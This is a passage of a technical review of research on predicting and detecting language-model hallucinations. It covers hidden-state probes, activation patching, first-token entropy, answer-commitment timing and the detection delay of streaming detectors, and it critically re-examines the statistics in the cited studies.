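Akarlar's prompt-end probe predicts a prompt's hallucination rate by compressing the hidden state to 20 numbers and applying a regularised linear regression. The prediction for each of the 61 prompts comes from a regression fitted to the other 60. At layer 15, the predicted and observed rates correlated at r = 0.776, higher than in any of 1,000 repetitions with shuffled rates.

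Within the three largest categories, the correlation mostly disappeared. It was −0.05 for invented subjects, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual prompts, but the last figure comes from only 14 prompts and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.066). The probe had mainly learned to tell one kind of prompt from another. The categories predict the rates better than the probe does. Guessing each prompt's rate as the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of about 0.84 on Akarlar's counts.

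*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same weakness in other detectors. A detector can learn, for example, that models usually get two-option questions right, and then predict "correct" for every such question without any information about the model's knowledge.

Akarlar instead interprets the result to mean that the prompt puts the model into one of a few "regimes", each with its own typical error rate, and that sampling decides the individual answer. Clustering the prompt-end states partly supports this, since five clusters account for 55% of the variation in hallucination rates and one contains only false-premise prompts. But the false-premise prompts also resemble one another as text, as do the sentences about invented treaties and theorems, so the experiment can't distinguish a regime inside the model from a recognisable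 style of prompt. Either way, the probe can warn early that a prompt is risky.

### Readings after the runs have separated

A probe that reads generated tokens can in principle distinguish two runs of the same prompt. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this with synthetic logic questions on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not stated an answer by then. Kirin then paired a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. The probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%).

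Differences between questions can't explain that result, so the first tokens did add information. But much of that information was visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens scored 75%. Both methods seem to have detected how soon a response gave its answer. In most pairs the incorrect response stated its answer first, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. On GSM8K the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

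*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sampled answers in reasoning models. Among ten sampled answers to the same question, its probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones much more often than chance, but on every dataset it did so less often than one would expect from its overall AUROC. The frequency of an answer among the ten samples predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

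These results support the timing argument's first premise, that readings improve once the model has generated some text, though the improvement is smaller within a question than in pooled scores. Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers by steering along probe directions all failed. Testing whether the state at an early position determines the answer requires changing that state.

### Patching one run into another

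Akarlar patched states between runs of the same prompt in both directions. A correction trial copies a state from a correct run into a hallucinated one, for example from a run that answered Naypyidaw into one that answered Yangon. A corruption trial does the reverse. The correction rate is the share of correction trials that end in a correct answer, and the corruption rate is the share of corruption trials that end in a hallucination.

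Each setting had 24 trials, three on each of eight splitting prompts. Akarlar first patched position 1 at each of the model's 28 layers, then varied the position at layer 20, and finally patched several consecutive positions at that layer.

| Patch | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1, best layer | 33.3% (layer 24) | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| Position 1, average over 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
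| Layer 20, varying the position | 29.2% at position 1, 12.5% by position 3 | 58% to 67% throughout |
| Layer 20, position 1 only | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Layer 20, positions 1 to 4 | 33.3% | 75.0% |
| No patch, new samples | 10.4% | not reported |

Two controls tested whether any disturbance would correct the answer. Copying in a correct state from a different prompt led to a correct answer in 12.5% of trials, as did copying in a state from another hallucinated run of the same prompt. The best correction rate was 33.3%, compared with 10.4% without patching (p = 0.025) and 12.5% in the different-prompt control (p = 0.056).

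Taken at face value, these results show that one patch usually turns a correct run into a hallucination, while the opposite patch seldom works. The opposite patch is even less effective after a few tokens, and it has to continue over several positions to succeed in even a third of trials. This is the strongest form of the claim that a warning comes too late, because it would mean that control is lost within three tokens of the prompt.

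### The attractor interpretation

Akarlar explains the asymmetry using attractors, an idea from dynamical systems. An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, and its basin is the set of starting points that end up there. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor and the bowl is its basin. On Akarlar's account, correct and hallucinated answers have separate basins, and a prompt whose answers split leaves the model near the boundary between them. The first sampled token sends it into one basin or the other. The hallucination basin is deep and the correct one shallow, so a single push is enough to move the model from a correct answer to a hallucinated one, but moving it back takes repeated pushes.

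Cherukuri and Varshney provide a theory of such basins. They define the centre μ(ℓ) of a basin at layer ℓ as the average hidden state over about 1,000 contexts that carry almost no information, such as the single word "Hello". The basin is a ball of radius r around that centre. A layer f contracts the ball if there is a number α below 1 such that

‖f(h) − μ(ℓ+1)‖ ≤ α‖h − μ(ℓ)‖

for every state h inside it. After k contracting layers in a row, a state that started in the ball lies within αᵏr of the centre. With α = 0.8 and ten layers, the distance falls to about a tenth of the original radius. The state has then lost most of what it held about the particular prompt, and the later layers produce a fluent but generic continuation.

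The theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't cover Akarlar's case. It describes one token passing up through the layers. The next token starts at the bottom with its own embedding, so contraction between layers doesn't imply that the model returns to an error from one token to the next. States inside the basin should also lead to much the same output whatever the context, but "the largest city in Myanmar" depends closely on the prompt. Invented details about the Edict of Valstrom might fit better. Cherukuri and Varshney also assume the conditions that make layers contract, including nearly uniform attention over the context. They expect these conditions to hold only in some regions, because contraction everywhere would destroy the information in the prompt.

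They measured how well hallucinated and factual states separate by classifying each state by its distance to the centre of each group, and used the result to decide whether a basin was present. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model Akarlar used, the AUROC was 0.984 for HaluEval questions, 0.738 for TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, and 0.663 for summaries, where they found no basin. On the HaluEval questions, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.983 and the larger Llama 3.1 8B only 0.571. The word-overlap control showed that wording alone can separate the groups on HaluEval. Two groups can also lie apart without either pulling states towards it.

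A direct way to test for a basin is to push a hidden state and see where it goes. Cherukuri and Varshney pushed hidden states towards the hallucination centre (the average hallucinated state) during generation on five prompts, and reported that the probability of hallucination rose. That probability presumably comes from a classifier applied to the hidden states, so the push could raise the classifier's output without making the text less true.

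Akarlar reports an early experiment that tried the opposite. A probe had found a hallucination direction with about 80% accuracy, but removing that direction during generation didn't prevent hallucinations, and the signal came back within two or three tokens. A basin would explain the return, but so would the text itself, because a wrong word the model has already written stays in the context and can affect every later token.

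The same applies to failed corrections. A patch changes one vector in one layer at one position, while the word "Yangon" remains available to the rest of the network. Patching experiments that don't involve hallucination also commonly show an asymmetry between breaking and repairing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of a circuit that depends on three components. Spoiling any one of them breaks the behaviour, but only one can restore it by itself. A correct answer could be easier to disrupt than to repair for this reason, even if the network has no basin.

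### Whether the patches did anything

In the patching results, Akarlar compared the correction rate with how often unpatched runs are correct, but did not compare the corruption rate with how often unpatched runs hallucinate. Both controls also test only correction. Unpatched runs must hallucinate often. Over the 27 splitting prompts, 55% of the original answers were hallucinations, and the eight prompts used for patching gave a correct answer in only 10.4% of new samples, so nearly 90% of those samples were either hallucinated or "other". A patch with no effect would therefore have a low correction rate and a high corruption rate.

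The experiment accidentally measured the missing figure, the hallucination rate without a patch. Akarlar planned to vary the patch position from 0 to 4. At position 0 both runs have the same hidden state, so the patch changes nothing and the model samples an answer as usual. Akarlar reports a corruption rate of 58% to 67% across all positions. If that includes position 0, as the plan implies, the unpatched hallucination rate is in the same range, only slightly below the 68.5% average for real patches.

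The results for individual layers point the same way. Akarlar gives the share of "other" answers at each layer, so the complete outcomes can be added up over all 28 layers and 672 trials in each direction:

| State copied in | Ended correct | Ended hallucinated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state into a hallucinated run | 107 (15.9%) | 452 (67.3%) | 113 (16.8%) |
| Hallucinated state into a correct run | 104 (15.5%) | 457 (68.0%) | 111 (16.5%) |

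In both rows, about 16% of the answers were correct and about two thirds were hallucinated, whether Akarlar copied a correct state into a hallucinated run or a hallucinated state into a correct run. The gap between the "correction" and "corruption" rates is large only because the first counts correct answers and the second counts hallucinations.

In the control that copies a state from one hallucinated run into another, 12.5% of runs ended correct, no fewer than among fresh samples of the prompt. That is only three of 24 trials, but it fits an explanation in which each trial behaved much like a new sample and the patch had little average effect. It fits less well with the more complicated possibility that the text already written and the copied state have real effects that cancel out when they pull the answer in opposite directions. In this control both favour the wrong answer, so very few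 runs should have recovered.

The layer 0 results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the first token settles the answer. Patching the lowest layer comes close to swapping the token, because all the layers above then work from the other run's token. If the first token settled the answer, this patch should nearly always turn a Yangon run into a Naypyidaw run, but across the eight prompts it produced a correct answer in only 25.0% of trials. Either the patch didn't work as intended, or the first token often leaves the answer open.

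The peak correction and corruption rates don't resolve the doubt about the asymmetry. If all 28 layers had a true correction rate of 16% and each were tested in 24 independent trials, the best layer would reach 33.3% more than half the time. Likewise, if they all had a true corruption rate of 68%, the best would reach 87.5% more than half the time. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory and calls for at least 100 trials per setting, with the layers chosen in advance.

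Repeating a setting also gave quite different figures. Akarlar ran the patch at layer 20 and position 1 in all three parts of the experiment, and the correction rate was 20.8% in the first, 29.2% in the second and 12.5% in the third. The corruption rate for the same patch was 87.5% in the first part and 58.3% in the third. (The table of controls lists 33.3% for layer 20, but that is the layer 24 result.) The variation between repeats is as large as the effects Akarlar interprets. The fall from 29.2% to 12.5% between positions 1 and 3 is a drop from seven successes to three. The rise from 12.5% to 33.3% with a longer patch is an increase from three to eight, and most of it would disappear if the one-position figure were the 29.2% from the second part.

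A better experiment would take a correct run, keep its first token, let the model write the rest again without a patch, and count how many of the new answers are correct and how many are hallucinated. Doing the same with hallucinated runs would show how much the first token determines the answer, and would provide a baseline for patching in each direction. The experiment would also need to cover more than a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. *REACT* applies the same edit at successive positions in larger reasoning models, which is a stronger test of whether later edits have less effect, although it measures safety rather than hallucination. Discarding the text and sampling again from the prompt is a different remedy, because it returns the model to a state from which both answers are still possible.

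## Locating the step at which an answer is chosen

Yeom and colleagues look for the token that selects the answer, which can come well after sampled runs begin to differ in wording. At each step they measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and they note how high it was when the model wrote something false instead.

The study covered 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions of them, trained further to follow requests. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained none of the accepted names for the correct answer.

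### Adding up the names of one answer

The probability of a single token can understate how much a model favours an answer, because many answers have several names. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions. If a model divides its probability between "computer" and "PC", a different answer can have a higher probability than either.

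Yeom and colleagues therefore add the names together. Let S be the set of first tokens of all accepted names for the correct answer. The concept probability mass at position t is

M(t) = Σ P(v | question, first t tokens of the answer)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in S. The names come from the question dataset, which usually lists between 5 and 20 per question. After adding variants with different capitalisation and spacing, S typically holds 12 to 20 tokens.

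In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", the first token of another accepted name. These add up to 0.490 (the paper gives 0.501, presumably because it includes rarer variants). The token "Mos", which begins "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so the model writes "Mos" even though the correct answer has more total probability.

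*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting can't change the outcome if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here "Mos" leads "Saint" by 0.068, while "St" and "C" have a combined probability of 0.246, more than enough to reverse the result.

Computing M requires the list of correct names, so it can be used to analyse errors after the fact but not as a detector. For Qwen3.5-9B Instruct, M at position 0 separates hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.887, but this depends on the list, which is not available to a probe.

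### Where the probability appears in a sentence

To see how M changes during a longer answer, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B Instruct to reply in complete sentences. They marked by hand the step at which each of 500 responses names its answer, called the commitment step, and aligned the responses at that step. Two or more steps before it, M separated correct from hallucinated responses no better than chance. Its AUROC peaked at the commitment step and fell back to chance within a few steps.

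Ordinary confidence scores are much worse at locating the choice. The AUROC of the generated token's own probability stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 throughout, with no peak. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, tended to rise at the commitment step. But the step with the highest entropy was the commitment step in only 20% of responses, and within one step of it in 32%.

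The sharp peak in M follows partly from how the researchers define it. In "The capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw", no accepted name begins with "capital" or "is", so M is close to zero at those steps whichever city the model is about to name. M falls again once the model has written the start of the name. It identifies the token at which the answer enters the text, but the model could have selected that answer several tokens earlier without any effect on M.

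The paper also gives conflicting values for the hallucinated responses. Its main text puts their average M at the commitment step at 0.77, against 0.92 for correct ones, while an appendix describes hallucinated responses as near zero at every step. If the figure of 0.77 is right, most responses with that value would, oddly, have to start with a correct first token and go wrong afterwards. When M is 0.77, a token outside S has a probability of at most 0.23, so greedy decoding would choose it only if every correct token had a lower probability still.

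### Right first token, wrong answer

That pattern is common in short answers. Instruction-tuned models usually start a short answer immediately, so they choose its first token at position 0. Yeom and colleagues call a hallucinated answer a commitment failure if M was at least 0.2 at that point. Such failures make up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest instruction-tuned models and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B.

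| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | Hallucinated answers | Commitment failures | Wrong first token | Correct first token, then divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
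| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |

The number of commitment failures also grows with model size, from 401 to 780 in the Llama models, so the percentage doesn't rise only because larger models make fewer other mistakes. The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the percentage rises with model size at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.4.

Across the nine instruction-tuned models, 21% of commitment failures resemble the Saint Basil's example, in which no correct name starts with the first token. The other 79% are multi-token divergences, in which the model writes a first token that fits the correct answer but then departs from it, as when it writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

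In Llama 3.1 70B, at least 610 of the 1,659 hallucinated answers (37%) began with a token that also begins a correct name. In the smallest Qwen model, the figure was 14%. The first token may therefore determine most wrong answers in small models, but in large ones a substantial share become wrong only later. This weakens Akarlar's claim, based on the early split between sampled runs, that the first token decides whether an answer will be false.

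A model that has written "Adam" might already be certain to continue with "Levine", so a first token shared with a correct name doesn't show that the choice was still open. The entropy of the second token gives some indication. When the second token no longer matched any correct name, the smallest Qwen model had an average entropy of 3.19 just before writing it. If the paper uses natural logarithms, that is as uncertain as a choice among 24 equally likely tokens. The averages for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B were 0.43 and 0.59, equivalent to splits between two tokens of about 84 to 16 and 72 to 28. So the small model was still very uncertain about the surname, and even the large ones often gave an alternative substantial probability.

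In the two largest instruction-tuned models, however, most divergences (77% and 83%) still matched a correct name after two tokens. The entropy of the second token in these cases was only 0.05 to 0.10. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the model had already committed to the wrong phrase, but the second token was still correct, so its low entropy shows confidence in a correct continuation. The error comes at the third token or later, where the paper doesn't report the entropy.

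Two features of the scoring make the number of divergences uncertain. First, the matching rule can misjudge answers. The paper's example of a late divergence is "George Washington Carver", where the correct answer is "George Washington", but the rule would accept that response because it contains the correct name. The rule would also reject "Queen Elizabeth" if the list of accepted names contained only "Queen Elizabeth II", so some apparent divergences may be shortened correct answers. Second, different names can begin with the same word. If "The Beatles" is an accepted name, S contains "The", so a model about to write "The Rolling Stones" appears to give the correct answer a lot of probability. The authors acknowledge this problem for words such as "Sir" and "Saint".

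### Whether the model had the answer

Yeom and colleagues argue that larger models increasingly fail on questions whose answers they have available. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which they say concentrates probability on fewer tokens. When the first token was wrong, the average probability the model gave it rose with model size in the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. It stayed near 0.3 in the base models.

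The failure rates fit that account less well. The largest base models also have high rates, 42% for Qwen and 40% for Llama, compared with 41% and 47% after instruction tuning. A clear gap appears in both families only at a stricter threshold, M of at least 0.4, where the rates are 27% and 20% for the base models and 36% and 37% for the tuned ones. Tuning seems to change how much probability the correct first token gets in these failures more than how often they occur.

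The paper's abstract also attributes the failures to probability being spread over several names for the correct answer. It compares failures with correct answers that had "matched" support, and reports that in Qwen3.5-9B the most likely correct token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. But the matching only required M to be at least 0.2 in both groups, and M averaged about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers. The groups therefore differed mainly in how much probability the correct answer had, rather than in how evenly that probability was split among its names.

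In Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, a single name held at least 95% of M in 82% of the failures with a wrong first token. The wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all the correct names combined. Choosing the answer with the highest total probability, instead of the most probable single token, would have corrected only two of these failures (1.8%), and four (2.4%) in Llama 3.1 70B. The Saint Basil's example therefore describes small and base models better. In the large tuned models, the correct answer was a plausible second choice, but the wrong one was usually more probable even when the correct names were combined.

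### Probing before and after one token

If the model already favours the wrong answer at position 0, a probe may be able to detect the error there. Yeom and colleagues tested this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions by fitting linear probes to the last layer of the Qwen3.5 models at positions 0 and 1.

| Size | Tuned, position 0 | Tuned, position 1 | Base, position 0 | Base, position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
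| 0.8B | 0.637 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.610 |
| 2B | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.771 |
| 4B | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| 9B | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.843 |

The extra token raised the average AUROC by 0.005 in the tuned models, though two of the four got slightly worse. In the base models the average gain was 0.030, but most of that came from the 2B model. Without the 2B model the average gain is 0.014, which may be noise with 1,000 questions.

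For the tuned models in this test, readings barely improve once the model has generated some text, although the timing argument starts from the premise that they do.

Multiple-choice questions, however, are a favourable case for an early probe. The prompt contains every option, so the model can compare them before it replies, and a single-letter reply reveals much less than a name would. Singh's larger gains, of 0.04 to 0.14, came from free-text answers and from reading the whole answer instead of only its first token.

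The 2B base model is the exception, and its gain may have come before the answer. On the short factual questions, it nearly always began with a blank line. If it did the same on multiple choice, the probe improved by 0.080 before the model wrote its answer, and a warning at position 1 would leave time to intervene. The paper doesn't report which token came first on the multiple-choice questions.

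Later readings can also be worse than early ones when models write out their reasoning. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports 14 combinations of model and dataset in which uncertainty measures taken over an early stretch of the reasoning predicted failure better than the same measures taken over all of the reasoning. In several of these combinations, the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

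### First-token entropy as a detector

A detector can also use the output probabilities directly, without a trained probe. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 likeliest candidates for the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 and compute

φ = 1 − H / ln 100, with H = −Σ p ln p

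Here H is the entropy, and φ measures confidence. φ is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. If Yangon has 60% of the probability and Naypyidaw has 40%, H is 0.673 and φ is 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang tested φ on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. A fourth model judged whether the answers were correct. The average AUROC was 0.820. A method that takes much more computation, sampling ten further answers and counting how many agree in meaning with the greedy one, averaged 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so φ is more safely described as matching the sampling method than as beating it. Combining the two raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average.

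When the answer starts immediately, φ is available at position 0, and a system could use it to stop the answer before generating any of it. A fairly good warning can therefore come before the answer is chosen.

But φ has limitations that follow from what Yeom and colleagues found. A model that gives 60% to "Saint" and 40% to "St" has the same φ as one that splits its probability the same way between Yangon and Naypyidaw, although "Saint" and "St" begin the same answer. A model that gives "Adam" a high probability gets a high φ even if it is about to write the wrong surname. And φ can't flag errors that a model makes with high confidence, as Gabriel and Wang acknowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) documents such errors after seemingly trivial changes to the prompt, on questions that the model can otherwise answer consistently and correctly.

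Confident errors may become a bigger problem as models get larger. A similar score, the probability of the generated token, can be compared across model sizes in Yeom and colleagues' data. Its AUROCs were 0.740 and 0.806 in the tuned 8B and 9B models, but 0.719 and 0.705 in the 70B and 72B ones.

### An answer preferred before it is written

When the model writes other text first, its preference can form well before the token that states the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct with questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in a template of five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". Before each token, the researchers computed how probable each complete verdict would be if it came next, and took

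δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

Because δ scores the whole verdict from an earlier point in the text, it can detect a preference that M would miss. The researchers placed commitment at the first token where δ favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the preference never switched. A margin of 2 corresponds to 88% against 12%.

On average, the preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict in four versions of the task. In a replication with stricter formatting, the lead was 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. Some of this lead comes from the template. Once the model has written "even", the reader can tell that the verdict will be "yes", but a line break, the word "Verdict" and a colon still come before it. These take up about as many tokens as the shortest lead, so in that case at least, the preference may have settled only after the text had already revealed the answer.

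The commitment date can also be identified only in hindsight, because nobody can know during generation whether a preference will switch again. A simple rule applied during generation, which stopped once δ had stayed large and kept the same sign for three steps, predicted the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time in the three versions about even sums. It was right 95% of the time in the fourth version, where the task was to pick the larger of two sums. Rules tuned on other runs were right in 90% to 100% of cases in the stricter replication, though they also used how far the response had progressed.

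The model gave ten wrong answers in the fourth version, and in eight of them the preference had settled before the answer, by 19 tokens on average. So δ indicates which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is true. But when the researchers pushed hidden states along a direction that predicts δ, the strongest push moved δ by 0.115 on average, against a typical margin of 2.58, and changed none of the final answers.

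In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three long-reasoning models after each sentence, forced the model to answer, and looked for the sentence that most increased its confidence. In gemma-4-26B this sentence came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the dataset, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later sentences rarely changed the answer, even when the model wrote that it was checking its work.

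Scalena and colleagues kept only problems on which reasoning made a large difference, so the results don't describe all answers. Their confidence score uses only an answer's first token, so they also left out any reasoning in which two different candidate answers began with the same token. This removes the cases in which the first token doesn't identify the answer, such as Adam Smith and Adam Levine.

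How early a model starts to favor an answer depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Across five models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.81 and 1.00 on three tasks, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped accuracy most. Models apparently work out more of the answer while writing when they need the written steps to reach it.

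A model can also reverse an early preference. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then gave hidden states from 22 runs to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Given the state just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 runs, including five of the six that went on to recommend driving.

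If those readings are right, the model leaned towards walking until just before it gave the opposite answer, so a readable preference doesn't mean the model has committed to an answer. But the evidence is thin. It covers one question and one model, and the oracle identified "drive" in only three of those six runs even after the recommendation had begun. The oracle answered "walk" for only 17% of the control states, but these came from texts about unrelated subjects, so they don't show what it would answer about a model that was considering both options without preferring either.

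### Settled agents, right and wrong

A probe that detects commitment might still help find hallucinations if wrong answers were less settled than right ones. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) examined this in agents, models that work through a task by repeatedly reasoning, using a tool and reading the result. Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions that required searching for evidence, ten times each at temperature 0.5. For each question, the researchers compared the hidden states of the ten runs at the fourth round of reasoning and tool use. They took high similarity as a sign that the runs had settled on one approach.

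Greater similarity went with less variation in the number of rounds between runs (r = −0.35), but it didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right, and 0.932 on 21 questions where it was nearly always wrong and mostly repeated the same answer. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.28), and the groups are too small to show that the two are equal, but the result gives no sign that similarity is lower when the agent consistently gets a question wrong.

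Some of the similarity arises because different runs retrieve the same documents. Overlap in retrieved text predicted consistent behaviour better than the hidden states did (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the hidden states did not improve the prediction. If all ten runs retrieve the same misleading page, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

The researchers also added an instruction after the third round telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Its behaviour varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, although the reduction relative to the unmodified agent wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Greater commitment didn't bring more correct answers, as accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither.

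Detecting that a model has committed to an answer is therefore a separate problem from detecting that the answer is wrong. Detecting commitment shows whether an intervention could still work, and estimating error shows whether one is needed. If the wrong answers in its training data are mostly hesitant ones, a probe trained on hallucination labels can score well by detecting hesitation, which is a lack of commitment, instead of error. Testing the probe only on questions that the model answers the same way in every sample, some correctly and some not, would show whether it detects anything more than hesitation.

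## How many tokens pass before a streaming detector raises the alarm

A streaming detector scores each token as the model writes it and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. Even with a delay of zero, the model has already written the first hallucinated token when the alarm comes.

### Why AUROC over all tokens hides the delay

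Researchers often evaluate these detectors by labelling every token as hallucinated or correct and computing one AUROC over all the tokens. A detector can have a higher AUROC than another and still raise the alarm later. Suppose a false passage is ten tokens long. One detector gives the first three tokens the same low score as correct text and the other seven a high score. Seven tokens then score higher than every correct token and three tie, so the AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, but the alarm comes three tokens late. Another detector gives a high score only to the first token, so it raises the alarm immediately, but its AUROC is 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55.

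In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measures the delay using RAGTruth, a dataset with human annotations of unsupported statements. Itkin treats the start of a hallucination as a change point, the moment when a series of measurements begins to follow a different distribution. Methods for finding change points are standard in industrial quality control.

The text follows a two-state Markov model, in which each token is either faithful or hallucinated and the chance that the next token is hallucinated depends only on the current token's state. In the training data, that chance was 0.44% after a faithful token and 90.7% after a hallucinated one. Hallucinated passages therefore last about 11 tokens on average (1/(1 − 0.907)), and about half of them end within seven. Letting the chance depend on the last four tokens instead of one improved the log-likelihood by less than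 1%.

### The CUSUM rule and Lorden's bound

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule that adds up evidence from successive tokens:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

Here x stands for the measurements taken at token t, p₁(x) is how likely they are in hallucinated text, and p₀(x) is how likely they are in faithful text. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. In the following example, the threshold is 3 and the hallucination starts at the fourth token.

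| Token | State | p₁/p₀ | Evidence, ln(p₁/p₀) | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | faithful | 0.37 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | faithful | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | faithful | 0.45 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | hallucinated | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | hallucinated | 9.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 (alarm) |

The delay is one token because the detector needs the evidence from both hallucinated tokens to raise the alarm. Without the reset at zero, the faithful tokens would have lowered the sum to −1.4, and it would have reached only 2.3 at the fifth token.

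Lorden's bound, a result from 1971, limits how fast any such detector can be:

average delay ≥ ln γ / D(P₁ ‖ P₀)

γ is the average number of faithful tokens between false alarms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the measurements in hallucinated and faithful text, which equals the average evidence that one hallucinated token provides. Itkin estimates D at 3.5. For a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per token, γ is 100 and ln γ is 4.6, so the bound is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

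The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and the bound it gives depends on how one estimates D. A second estimator gave 2.8, which raises the bound to 1.6 tokens. The bound applies only to the 33 measurements Itkin used, which include text statistics, the generator's token probabilities and scores from a model that checks whether one text follows from another. They don't include hidden states, so a detector that reads hidden states could have a different bound.

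A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per token is also high in practice. An average response has about 120 tokens, so a response with no hallucination would trigger more than one false alarm on average. Allowing only one false alarm per 100 such responses, or one per 12,000 tokens, would raise the bound to 2.7 tokens.

### Measured delays and missed hallucinations

Itkin tested the detectors on 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained a hallucination, and counted only the first hallucination in each. Two of the detectors score every token separately, while the others use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. Itkin set all the thresholds to give one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

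| Detector | Average delay when it catches the hallucination | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |
| Lorden's bound | 1.3 tokens | – |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations, so the detectors' average delays cover different sets of responses. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

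Even when the detector catches a hallucination, its delay of 11.5 tokens is about as long as the average hallucinated passage. If the delay doesn't depend on the length of the passage, roughly two thirds of passages would end before the alarm.

The detection rates are harder to interpret because Itkin counts a response as a miss if the detector raises a false alarm before the hallucination begins. This may explain why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 19% of hallucinations with one false alarm per 50 tokens but 32% with one per 200. A stricter threshold would normally catch fewer hallucinations, but here it also leaves fewer responses with an early false alarm.

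An alarm that goes off at random, with a probability of 1% at every token, can be tested on a 120-token response whose hallucination begins after 50 tokens. It stays silent for those 50 tokens in 61% of cases, and then goes off during the remaining 70 tokens in 51% of those. It would therefore catch 31% of hallucinations, with an average delay of about 30 tokens, which is almost exactly the logistic regression's result. The comparison is rough, because hallucinations start at different points and a real detector's false alarms may cluster in certain responses. But it suggests that, at this false-alarm rate, catching 30% of hallucinations is weak evidence that a detector works. The shorter delays of the other detectors are better evidence that they respond to the hallucination.

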